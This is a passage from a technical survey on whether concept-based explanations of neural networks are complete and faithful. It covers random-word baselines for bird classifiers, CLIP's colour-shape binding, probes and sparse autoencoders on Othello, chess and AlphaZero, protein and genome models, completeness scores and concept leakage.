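A classifier that uses many concepts can be accurate even when the concepts are meaningless, so high accuracy is not good evidence for these explanations. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, tested this on CUB by replacing attributes written by GPT-3 with phrases of one to five random English words. CLIP scored each photograph for each phrase, and a linear classifier learned to recognise the species from the scores. With 512 phrases, the random words did as well as the real attributes. Their accuracy fell slightly with 256 phrases and sharply with 64.

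This is because an image's vector can be recovered from its scores on enough phrases, even meaningless ones. Suppose the image's vector is (3, 1) and two meaningless phrases have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). Multiplying the image's vector by each gives scores of 4 and 2. Half their sum is 3 and half their difference is 1, which recovers the image's vector. In general, if T is the matrix of phrase vectors and v is the image's vector, the scores are Tv. When T has an inverse, a classifier that would have used Wv can use (WT⁻¹)(Tv) instead and get the same result. The CLIP vectors in this test had 512 numbers, and vectors for random phrases point in nearly perpendicular directions, so 512 phrases are enough.

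Fewer may be enough in practice. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that real images fill only a small part of the vector space, which makes their vectors easier to recover. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they found that several established bottleneck methods barely outperformed random directions when both used the same number of concepts.

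Limiting how many concepts can contribute makes the test harder to pass with random words, but it isn't always enough. In the original language-guided method, the detector checked each concept only on images of the classes a language model had assigned it to. A concept found in only one class is practically a label for that class. When De Santis and colleagues gave this method random words, it came close to the unrestricted network's accuracy with only one or two concepts per prediction. For their comparison, they therefore used a modified version that checks every concept on every image.

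Their own method also benefits from this effect. On CUB, its real concepts beat random words when three to five of them contributed to a prediction, but the two did about equally well at ten or more. So the results at five concepts are some evidence that the concepts' meanings matter, but higher scores with longer explanations are not.

Random words succeed because the classifier can learn how to use them. A test can prevent this by keeping the classifier fixed, as DISCOVER does with its decoder. Schmalwasser and colleagues ran such a test on drawings of single objects that differ in shape, colour and texture. The correct rule for turning these concepts into 36 classes is known, so they compared a classifier trained on the concept scores with one that applies the rule.

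| Source of the concept labels | Trained classifier | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| True labels, but on very different images | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| CLIP | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Object detector | 1.00 | 0.04 |

With the detector's labels, the trained classifier was perfect, but the correct rule did hardly better than guessing (0.03). The concept scores still separated the classes, but they no longer meant "red" or "striped". Random errors did little harm because they average out over many images, whereas a consistent mistake, such as marking "boat" wherever there is water, becomes part of the concept. The detector's labels would probably give better results on photographs, since its training had not prepared it for geometric shapes on a white background.

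### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

Human labels don't guarantee meaningful scores either. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) gave classifiers the workers' answers for each photograph without the image. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds, while bottleneck models commonly exceed 70%. This gap suggests that the models rely on more than the listed concepts. However, 37.5% isn't a strict limit on the accuracy possible from the concepts alone, because the answers contain mistakes and an image can show finer differences than "present" or "absent".

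Much of the problem comes from how Koh and colleagues cleaned the labels. They applied the majority answer for each species to all its photographs, so a photograph can be labelled with a leg colour even when the bird's legs are hidden. These labels match the workers' answers for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. Two standard models still predict the labels with about 95% accuracy, which they could hardly do without first recognising the species and inferring its typical features.

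Saralajew and colleagues tested where this information comes from by limiting how much of the image each concept score could depend on. A simple classifier recovered the species from the scores 72% of the time when each score could depend on the whole image, 43% with patches of 33 × 33 pixels, and 16% with patches of 9 × 9 pixels. The smallest patches also made the concept predictions much worse, so not all of the drop comes from removing shortcuts.

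Even the scores from small patches often came from the wrong part of the bird. Scores for head concepts peaked near the head 80% of the time, but those for body concepts peaked near the body only 18% of the time. The head identifies the species well, so the models used it to predict body, wing and tail concepts too. Training on the workers' separate answers for each photograph raised the body figure to 46%.

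A classifier trained on CLIP's scores can give the most weight to the wrong concepts for a class. *Do Vision-Language Pretrained Models Learn Composable Primitive Concepts?* (2022) reports that the concepts a classifier weighted most were the right ones for the bird species 96.5% of the time when it was trained on true concept labels and 37.6% of the time when it was trained on CLIP's scores. The classifier trained on CLIP's scores didn't get the full set of concepts right for any species.

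### Which colour belongs to which object?

Even perfect scores for "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere" wouldn't distinguish a red cube beside a blue sphere from a blue cube beside a red sphere. This is the binding problem again, with colours and shapes in place of words and positions.

In *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2022), Lewis and colleagues tested whether CLIP could match colours to the right shapes. CLIP had to choose among five labels for each computer-generated scene, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. With one object, it chose the right label, such as "red cube", at least 92% of the time. With two objects, the wrong labels included swapped combinations, such as "red sphere" and "yellow cube" for a picture of a red cube and a yellow sphere. Accuracy was between 7% and 31%, depending on the combinations tested. Lewis and colleagues also replaced CLIP's text vectors with vectors built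 from fillers and roles, which they trained to match CLIP's image vectors. On new combinations of colour and shape, these vectors scored 20%.

However, the image vectors do contain the missing information. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) attributes the failure to the comparison between images and texts. A classifier trained on image vectors alone can recover which colour goes with which shape.

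*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) examined how CLIP stores this. The researchers computed a vector for each kind of object, such as a red cube, by averaging CLIP's vectors for all the scenes containing one. The sum of two such vectors explained 75% to 78% of the variance in CLIP's vectors for two-object scenes, and up to 84% with separate averages for each position. They could also edit a scene's vector by subtracting one object's vector and adding another's. On one set of scenes, a classifier gave the intended result for 98% of the edited vectors.

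Training accounts for only part of this structure. Uselis and colleagues report results for an untrained copy of CLIP's image network on one image set, where it reached 47% to 53%, compared with 75% to 84% for the trained network. The untrained network may have some of the same structure because a picture of two separate objects is already close to a sum of two pictures.

A larger weakness is that each combination of colour and shape has its own averaged vector, so the sums and edits can't rule out memorisation. To test whether the vectors follow a regular pattern, Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's scene vectors from a written list of the colours and shapes, then tested them on scenes made entirely of unseen objects. Once training covered more than 30% of the objects, the predicted vectors contained the right colours and shapes with over 80% accuracy. But they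 contained the right combinations less than 20% of the time for CLIP's image vectors, and less often still for DINOv2, a vision network trained without captions.

This test is the closest vision equivalent of the test on unseen pairings that GPT-OSS passed on five of six tasks, and CLIP and DINOv2 fail it. The two models may store each object as a separate item, or follow a pattern that the small networks couldn't learn. Uselis and colleagues also tried a formula that multiplies colour and shape vectors element by element, and it did no better on these combinations. Elementwise multiplication is more restrictive than a tensor product, so the result doesn't fully rule out a TPR.

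Neural networks can learn a regular code for objects if training covers enough of the possible objects. Uselis and colleagues trained about 500 models from scratch on descriptions of artificial scenes, varying the number of possible objects and the share that training covered. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy on unseen ones jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as coverage rose from 30% to 40%. The multiplication formula fitted best in the models that were most accurate on unseen objects. Most of these models were given lists of symbols, not pictures, but models trained on simple images gave similar results.

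Another approach builds filler-role structure into a vision model. An exact TPR is too rigid for many images, so *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products* (2024) requires only that the model's representation lie close to one. Unbinding then recovers each filler approximately. If the representation is the matrix P + E, where P is an exact TPR and E is a small error, multiplying by the unbinding vector u gives the true filler plus Eu, which is small unless u is too long. The roles could be properties such as shape and colour, with "cube" and "red" as fillers. As with the concepts in Steerling-8B, success here shows that a network can learn such a structure, but doesn't show whether ordinary vision networks have it.

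### How close anyone has come to a full substitution test

No published study appears to have replaced a vision network's vectors with explicit ones at every layer, as McCoy and colleagues did for GPT-OSS. SpLiCE comes closest on photographs, because CLIP's text vectors stay the same when the sum of words replaces the image vector. But it replaces only the image network's final vector. It also uses that vector to choose the words, so the description isn't derived independently from the picture.

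Bhalla and colleagues also trained a classifier on CLIP's own vectors for CIFAR-100 and then tested it on the sums. It scored 0.96 with three words per image, compared with 0.97 on the original vectors, and using up to 117 words hardly changed the result. Since three words were almost enough, the test is a weak check on the description.

A full test would be most practical on artificial scenes of simple objects such as cubes and spheres, because the program that draws them already has a complete list of what they contain. Many vision networks divide an image into patches and compute a vector for each patch at every layer. The researcher would have to describe what each patch contains and what its vector encodes about the rest of the scene. For a photograph, the description would also have to cover textures, lighting, partly hidden objects and whatever else the network encodes, and nobody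 has a vocabulary for all of this.

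## Does it carry over to games and scientific data?

The rules of a board game give us a complete vocabulary for describing its positions, which nobody has for photographs. If we know which piece stands on each square of a chessboard, whose turn it is, and a few facts about earlier moves, such as whether the king may still castle, we know which moves are legal. So we can ask whether a complete description of the position is enough to explain a network that plays the game.

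### Reading the board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs change to that player's colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The paper used Othello because it has far too many possible games for a model to memorise. The model learned to predict legal moves, and its activations contained the state of the board.

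Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, studied this model and a similar one trained on the moves of 16 million human chess games. The chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. They listed every simple fact about a position, such as "there is a knight on f3", which gives 768 properties for chess (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and 128 for Othello.

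Even a complete list can fail if it uses the wrong labels. Linear probes can read the chess model's activations if the labels are "mine" and "yours", but earlier work found that they fail with "white" and "black". Both sets of labels contain the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is, but converting between them means reversing every label after each move. A linear probe can't do that because it computes a fixed weighted sum of the activations.

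Karvonen and colleagues then trained more than 500 SAEs on each model and checked whether the features they found match the list. They used the F1 score, which combines precision P (how often the property holds when the feature is active) with recall R (how often the feature is active when the property holds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Coverage is the best F1 score that any single feature achieves for a property, averaged over all the properties on the list. Board reconstruction uses the features together. The researchers use 1,000 games to find features that indicate some property with at least 95% precision. In 1,000 other games, they fill in the board from whichever of these features are active, and compute the F1 score of the result.

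The two measures can differ a lot. Suppose four features respond to a knight on f3, each with a different arrangement of pawns, and each is active in a quarter of the positions that have this knight. Each feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so the best F1 score for a single feature is 0.4. But whenever the knight is there, one of the four is active, so together they identify it perfectly.

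| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Many of the chess features respond to combinations of pieces, which explains much of the gap between coverage and reconstruction. The probes did better on both measures because the researchers trained them with the correct labels. In this case, starting from a written list recovered more of the board than naming features afterwards. Karvonen and colleagues left out pieces on their starting squares, because anyone can guess those from how far the game has gone. Including them would have raised the reconstruction score of an SAE on the chess model's first layer from 0.01 to 0.52, even though that layer contains very little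 information about the board.

These experiments read the board from the activations. A substitution test would instead start from a written description of the board, which might need many entries at once. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that some late parts of an Othello model had nearly 128 active features at a time, about as many as there are numbers in the model's vectors. The researchers suspected that their training method partly caused this.

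### From the position to a good move

The Othello model only had to predict legal moves in random games, and the board determines which moves are legal. A chess player also has to judge which legal move is best. The position determines the best move in principle, but finding it takes computation. A network that does this computation may store intermediate results that a list of pieces and squares doesn't include.

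Karvonen and colleagues therefore wrote a second list of properties that matter for strategy. It includes forks, where one piece attacks several valuable pieces at once, and pins, where a piece can't move without exposing the king behind it.

| Property | Linear probe | SAE coverage | SAE coverage, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| The player has both bishops | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
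| The player can give check next move | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The perfect score for check isn't impressive, because chess notation marks a check with a plus sign. The scores for the bishops and for giving check are hardly better than those from a model with random weights, so they are weak evidence that the SAE found these concepts. The trained model clearly does contain some information about forks, but even the probe often gets them wrong. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't represent such properties linearly, and that further experiments are needed to find out whether it represents them at all.

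Stronger chess networks also compute possible future moves, so a description of such a network would need to include those moves as well as the current position. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), Jenner and colleagues found in 2024 that the chess network Leela had learned to look ahead.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

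AlphaZero, developed by DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search program uses both to explore possible continuations. The network receives the positions of all the pieces as input, so an explanation needs to show what the network computes from them.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested how much of this can be described in terms of human chess theory. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program with hand-written formulas for concepts such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move), and added 116 of their own. For each concept, they trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on other positions. They repeated this for all 20 layers of the network's main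 body and at many stages of its training.

Probes could detect many of the concepts, including whether the player can capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move. An earlier version of the study (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) reports that probes predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position with an r² above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards. Probes did worst on concepts involving pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. The method may be at fault, because it pushed the probes to use few of the 16,384 numbers in each layer, and there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces.

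Most concepts became readable around 32,000 steps into a training run of a million. To see which ones mattered to AlphaZero's estimate of the outcome, McGrath and colleagues also predicted that estimate from the concepts. Material, the total value of each side's pieces, began to matter after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps and became much more important from 32,000. By 128,000 steps, the piece values that best predicted AlphaZero's estimates were close to those in chess textbooks.

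The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who co-wrote the paper, came to a similar view by comparing games from versions of AlphaZero at different stages of training, before he saw the other results. He considered the version at 16,000 training steps crude in how it evaluated material. That version lost all 100 games against the version at 32,000 steps. He thought later versions improved mainly in king safety and in judging which attacks would work.

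A probe's mistakes can also be informative. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's score was most wrong. In all 12 where it was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's formula can leave out the rest of an exchange because its search will play it out. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through, so its network has to account for the remaining moves. The probe had therefore found something close to Stockfish's score but not identical to it.

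For most concepts, accuracy rose over roughly the first ten layers and then stopped improving, so McGrath and colleagues infer that their list of human concepts describes only the earlier part of the network. When they split the later layers' activations into components without using labels, they couldn't explain most of the components. A few concepts, such as threats, became harder to read in later layers, perhaps because the network had finished using them or had stored them in a more complicated form. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50 to 65% in deeper ones.

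Even a perfect probe wouldn't show that the vocabulary explains the activations. An r² of 0.75 means that AlphaZero's activations predict most of the variation in Stockfish's score, whereas FVE measures how well a description predicts the activations. A layer could encode Stockfish's score along one direction and use its thousands of other dimensions for things nobody has named. The study also didn't test whether AlphaZero uses the concepts it contains. McGrath and colleagues explain that editing one concept at a time is difficult because chess concepts depend on each other. For instance, if a queen is shielding its king, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check.

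### Concepts with no human name

If the later layers contain ideas that chess players have no words for, a different method has to find them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, started from the plans AlphaZero prefers. They took positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with a worse one that its search had considered. Let z⁺ₜ be the activation after t moves of the chosen continuation, and z⁻ₜ the activation after t moves of the worse one. They looked for a vector v with few non-zero entries such that

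v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

The vector v then represents something that is at least as strong throughout the better plan as in the worse one. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality was reversed.

This produced many candidates, and Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways:

- **Can another player learn it?** They collected positions that illustrate each concept and used an early version of AlphaZero as a student. The student had to agree with the final version on fewer than 20% of the moves at first, and then improve on new positions after training on examples. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
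- **Is it new?** They checked whether they could rebuild v more accurately from activations for AlphaZero's games than from activations for human games. This removed a further 27.1% of what was left.

Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters. Passing the novelty filter is fairly weak evidence that an idea is new to people, since a concept can fit AlphaZero's games better than human games and still occur in some human ones.

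Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts, without being told what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change (percentage points) |
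|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. With this many rises and falls, the usual formula gives at least 0.32, so the gain is less certain than the paper suggests. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have learned to expect surprising moves in general, but think players this strong already look for them.

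One of the puzzles shows what the concepts are like. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where it attacked a knight and provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the advanced pawn weakens Black's king. A few moves later, White can therefore give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which textbooks value at three points less than the queen. Without the pawn on h6, White would be losing.

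Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind this puzzle as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes. They admit that such descriptions may be incomplete, and that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for this concept have in common. The grandmaster who studied it solved 0 of 4 puzzles beforehand and 2 of 4 afterward. So a person may be able to learn a concept from examples even if nobody can define it. But until someone can state what this concept means, it can't be part of an explicitly interpretable representation.

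Other chess networks seem easier to interpret. *Chessformer* (2026) extracts 8,192 features from the chess model Maia-3 and links each feature's activity to particular squares. It calls the features "highly interpretable" and prints the first 20 from each layer, which is roughly a random sample. But it judges each feature by the positions that activate it most strongly, which doesn't show how much of the model's play the features explain together.

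### How Stockfish lost its hand-written evaluation

A list of concepts can also fall short in performance, and Stockfish is an unusually clear example. For years its developers scored positions with a formula that experts wrote by hand from chess concepts and tuned through large numbers of test games. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that in August 2020 they added a small neural network that also scores positions. The network takes basic inputs, such as the positions of the pieces, and learned from the scores of millions of positions.

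Chess Programming Wiki puts the network's early improvement over the hand-written evaluation at around 100 Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. At first, Stockfish's developers kept both and used the network only when the two sides had roughly equal material. The gap later grew to about 250 points, according to *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow*, a forum post that quotes Stockfish's documentation. With a gap that size, the stronger player can expect to score about 81% of the available points.

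Stockfish's developers removed its hand-written evaluation in 2023. In a message reproduced in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023), they called it "probably the best of its class" but no longer important to the program's strength. It made up about a quarter of the code. They had hoped it would suggest further inputs for the network, but it did not. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release to rely entirely on neural networks for evaluation.

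The experts may have missed important concepts, or they may have had the right ones and combined them badly. The change in strength doesn't show which, because the network learned its features and their weights together. Still, McGrath and colleagues used the same kind of expert list to describe AlphaZero, and a representation built only from the terms on such a list would probably leave out some of what makes a modern chess network strong.

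### Proteins and genomes

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict amino acids from the rest of the chain. Biologists have no rulebook for proteins, but researchers can look for matches between the model's features and entries in the Swiss-Prot database. It records what is known about many proteins, including which parts bind to other molecules and which form particular structures.

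*InterPLM* (2024) compared SAE features and the network's individual neurons against 433 Swiss-Prot concepts, and the features matched far more of them. In a control with randomised networks, no feature matched a biological concept, although hundreds matched single types of amino acid. A match with an amino acid type is therefore not evidence that a network has learned biology, since the type is already part of the input.

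Some groups of features had no match in Swiss-Prot, and the researchers examined several by hand. One responded to glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Biologists already know these enzymes well, so in this case the missing match reflected incomplete labels rather than a new discovery.

Results are similar for Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all domains of life. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports features for the boundaries between exons (the parts of a gene that the cell keeps) and introns (the parts it cuts out), and for the sites where regulatory proteins attach to DNA. Other features correspond to elements of protein structure and to prophages, which are viral genomes embedded in bacterial DNA. In *Interpreting Evo 2*, the company Goodfire says that it found these features with an SAE on layer 26 and compared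 many of them with standard biological concepts.

Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* displays such features across 100 bacterial genomes and ranks them by how accurately they identify known concepts. Many have very high F1 scores. But the display selects features that correspond to known concepts, so it doesn't show what share of all features have a match.

*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, presented in 2026, tested Evo 2 more systematically. SAE features were more interpretable than the model's raw vectors in 42 of 55 evaluations (76%) based on human annotations of genomes. The SAE therefore usually made known concepts easier to find. The 76% doesn't measure how many features have a biological name, because a feature could match none of the annotated concepts without affecting the result.

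A substitution test based on the Swiss-Prot entries would better measure how much the databases leave out. The drop in a protein model's accuracy at predicting amino acids would show how much the model depends on information missing from the entries.

### Having a vocabulary and covering the network

The cases differ both in whether a vocabulary exists and in how much of the network it covers.

| Network | Is there a vocabulary? | Does it cover what the network uses? |
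|---|---|---|
| Othello model | Yes, a complete one for the board | Probably most of it, since the task is only to predict legal moves |
| Chess model trained on lists of moves | Complete for the board, partial for strategy | Well for pieces, unclear for forks and pins |
| AlphaZero | Yes, from chess theory | Partly, and mainly in earlier layers |
| Protein models and Evo 2 | Yes, but incomplete | Unknown |

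The answers in the last column are estimates, because none of these studies appears to have run a substitution test with a written description.

Whatever the vocabulary misses is also easier to investigate in chess than in proteins. Schut and colleagues could play out AlphaZero's plan and see that the pawn on h6 mattered, even though they struggled to put the concept into words. A protein feature with no match might reflect a gap in the database, a mixture of several properties, an accident of how the SAE was trained, or something biologists haven't discovered. An expert can check for a database gap by seeing whether they recognise the feature, as with the glycosyltransferases, but confirming a discovery would usually take laboratory work.

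## Why is a complete list of features so hard to write?

Biologists can't yet name everything a protein model encodes, and nobody has a vocabulary for everything in a photograph. More labelling would close some of these gaps, but it wouldn't solve every problem with writing a complete list. Some of the remaining problems would affect a list of any length.

### Knowing the task in advance

DISCOVER can only test a role scheme that someone has already thought of. The scheme that worked best for GPT-OSS used roles designed for each task, and a person had to write the parser that assigned them. Writing the parser was possible because the tasks were what McCoy and colleagues call fully systematic, meaning that fixed rules determine the answer from the parts and their arrangement.

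Ordinary language is only partly systematic. "The spy kicked the ball" and "The spy kicked the bucket" have the same structure, but the second usually means that the spy died. Researchers could put idioms on a list of exceptions, but many other irregularities are matters of degree. "Red" stands for different colours in "red wine", "red hair" and "red brick". A parser would assign the same roles in "Could you open the window?" and "Could you lift a car?", but usually only the first is a request, because of what people know about windows and cars.

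A network that predicts text well has to record such differences, and no one has rules for what it should record in each case. McCoy and colleagues observe that neural networks outperform every known symbolic program in these domains, so researchers can't take the missing features from a program either. The method is therefore easiest to apply to tasks people already understand, where they have the least to learn from the network.

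However, a researcher doesn't need a full theory of the task. The description of an arithmetic problem given to GPT-OSS contained only the digits and signs, not the steps of the calculation. In the three language tasks, numbered positions, which require no knowledge of grammar, came close to the best scheme. Wrong schemes tend to fail, so a researcher can learn by trial and error. In 2020, Soulos and colleagues built a version of DISCOVER that forms its own role schemes, but someone then has to work out what those roles mean.

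### Counting the features

Binding words to roles reduces the number of features. With 50,000 words and 100 roles, for example, 50,100 vectors can replace a list of 5,000,000 word-role pairs.

But the number of roles rises sharply when each token's vector also describes the tokens before it, as in the best scheme for GPT-OSS. A role then combines the functions of two tokens, as in "subject noun, as seen from the verb", so doubling the number of functions quadruples the number of possible pairs. The code execution task had 99 functions, which could form 9,801 pairs, and the scheme used 3,771 of them. The data has to contain enough examples of each pair to fit its vector.

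The descriptions also get longer with each token. The first token's vector has one term, the second's has two, and so on, which adds up to n(n + 1)/2 terms at each layer for n tokens. That is 5,050 terms for a prompt of 100 tokens and about 50 million for a document of 10,000.

Researchers could use fewer vectors by building each role from two parts. "Subject noun, as seen from the verb" would be the product of a vector for "subject noun" and a vector for "as seen from the verb", so 100 functions would need only 200 vectors. TPRs allow this, but McCoy and colleagues treated every role as a single unit. The products would be larger, though. If each vector has 20 numbers, a filler and a single role give 400 numbers, while a filler and two role parts give 8,000, so the matrix W would have to be 20 times as large.

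Fitting the descriptions also takes a lot of computing. McCoy and colleagues used a little over 3,000 GPU hours on GPT-OSS. Most of that time went to comparing five role schemes on six tasks, with five repeats and a separate fit for each of 25 layers, which makes 3,750 fits. Fitting one scheme to one task once, across all 25 layers, therefore took at most about 20 GPU hours. A large company could afford this for many more tasks, but people would still have to think of the schemes and write the parsers.

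### Measuring completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a way to measure whether a set of concepts is sufficient to explain a network's predictions. They score each input for every concept, use a function g to turn the scores back into an activation, and let the rest of the network produce an answer. The completeness score is

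η = (A_concepts − A_random) / (A_network − A_random),

where A_concepts is the accuracy with the best possible g, A_network is the accuracy of the original network, and A_random is the accuracy of guessing. If these are 70%, 90% and 10%, the score is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75.

This is a kind of substitution test, but it's easier to pass than DISCOVER's. DISCOVER fits its vectors to match the network's activations, whereas Yeh and colleagues train g to produce correct answers. In their experiments, g was a small neural network. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) points out that training g can take a long time, and shows that no training is needed in the simplest case, with one yes/no concept and a yes/no prediction.

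A list can include most of the relevant features and still get a low score. Yeh and colleagues describe a model that combines several independent yes/no properties with XOR, so that it answers "yes" when an odd number of them hold. Each property holds half the time. If the list omits one property, it reverses the answer on half the inputs, and nobody can do better than guessing from the others. A list with nine of ten relevant properties therefore scores 0, the same as an empty list, and a researcher who added the properties one at a time would see no improvement in the score until the last.

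A high score can also be misleading, because it doesn't measure whether the concepts mean anything. Yeh and colleagues suggest that if a set of concepts scores well but makes no sense to people, the network may be relying on concepts that are hard to explain. Random words succeeded in bird classification, so another possibility is that the concept scores merely preserve the activation in a different form and g decodes it.

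Like the scores for GPT-OSS, the completeness score is based on how many answers are correct, rather than how many match the original network's. It also applies to only one task, so a list that is complete for identifying birds may omit everything the network represents about the background.

Explaining one task doesn't require listing every feature, but Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that incomplete lists are normal in practice. Labelling many concepts is expensive, and it's hard to know in advance which ones a task will require. Lists written by language models haven't solved this, since the classifiers built on them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

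### Extra information in concept scores

When a list of concepts is incomplete, a network can become more accurate by storing the missing information in the scores for the listed concepts. This is called leakage, and Madsen and colleagues tried to prevent it in Steerling-8B.

Suppose a network has to tell horses, zebras and tigers apart, and "striped" is the only concept on its list. All three animals are equally common. The true value of "striped" separates horses from the other two, so a classifier that knows only this value is right at most two thirds of the time. But training could produce these scores:

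| Animal | True value of "striped" | Network's score |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0 | 0.1 |
| Zebra | 1 | 0.7 |
| Tiger | 1 | 0.9 |

If a score above 0.5 counts as "striped", the network always labels stripes correctly. The classifier can also identify all three animals, because it can treat 0.7 as "zebra" and 0.9 as "tiger". Anyone who read the explanation would think the network had recognised a zebra by its stripes alone. If they then corrected the zebra's score from 0.7 to 1, the classifier would probably output "tiger".

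*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could matter in medicine. A model might recommend cancer treatment using concepts that doctors read from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts don't cover. During training, the model could learn to encode information about the spread in its score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrected the grade would then unknowingly change that information too.

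To measure leakage, Parisini and colleagues compare how much the predicted score ĉ and the true value c reveal about the answer y:

CTL = max(0, I(ĉ; y)/H(y) − I(c; y)/H(y)).

H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I(c; y) is how much knowing c reduces it. In the animal example, H(y) is 1.58 bits. Knowing the true value of "striped" removes 0.92 bits, or 58% of the uncertainty, while knowing the network's score removes all of it. The leakage is the difference between these two fractions, 0.42. The leakage for a whole model is the average over all the concepts.

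Ordinary accuracy measures can fail to detect leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple shapes, and both predicted all the concepts and answers correctly. They then replaced the predicted concepts with the true values. One model did as well as a classifier trained on true values, while the other's accuracy was 67 percentage points lower. The models differed only in how strongly training had rewarded correct concepts. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this kind of drop in accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so CTL is a useful but imperfect warning.

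A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck, 0.098 for a design that gives each concept a vector instead of a single number, and 0.108 for a probabilistic design. A fourth design, ECBM, scored only 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concept scores don't explain the prediction. These figures come from one training run per design, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

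*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage more directly. The researchers shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so the labels carried no information about them, and retrained each model. A model that uses only the values of the concepts should then do no better than guessing. The paper's proposed design showed no sign of leakage in this test or a second one. The label-free bottleneck, which takes its concepts from GPT-3, leaked strongly because its classifier could infer the class from the exact scores.

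### Removing the leak or keeping it

The simplest remedy is to round every score to "yes" or "no" and train the classifier separately on the true concept labels. In the animal example, zebras and tigers would both get a "yes", and the extra information would be gone. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding as an ad hoc way to restrict information. Rounding also makes models less accurate. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared five designs trained on concept labels. Continuous scores leaked more information than yes/no scores, but the models with yes/no scores were often worse at the task and harder to train.

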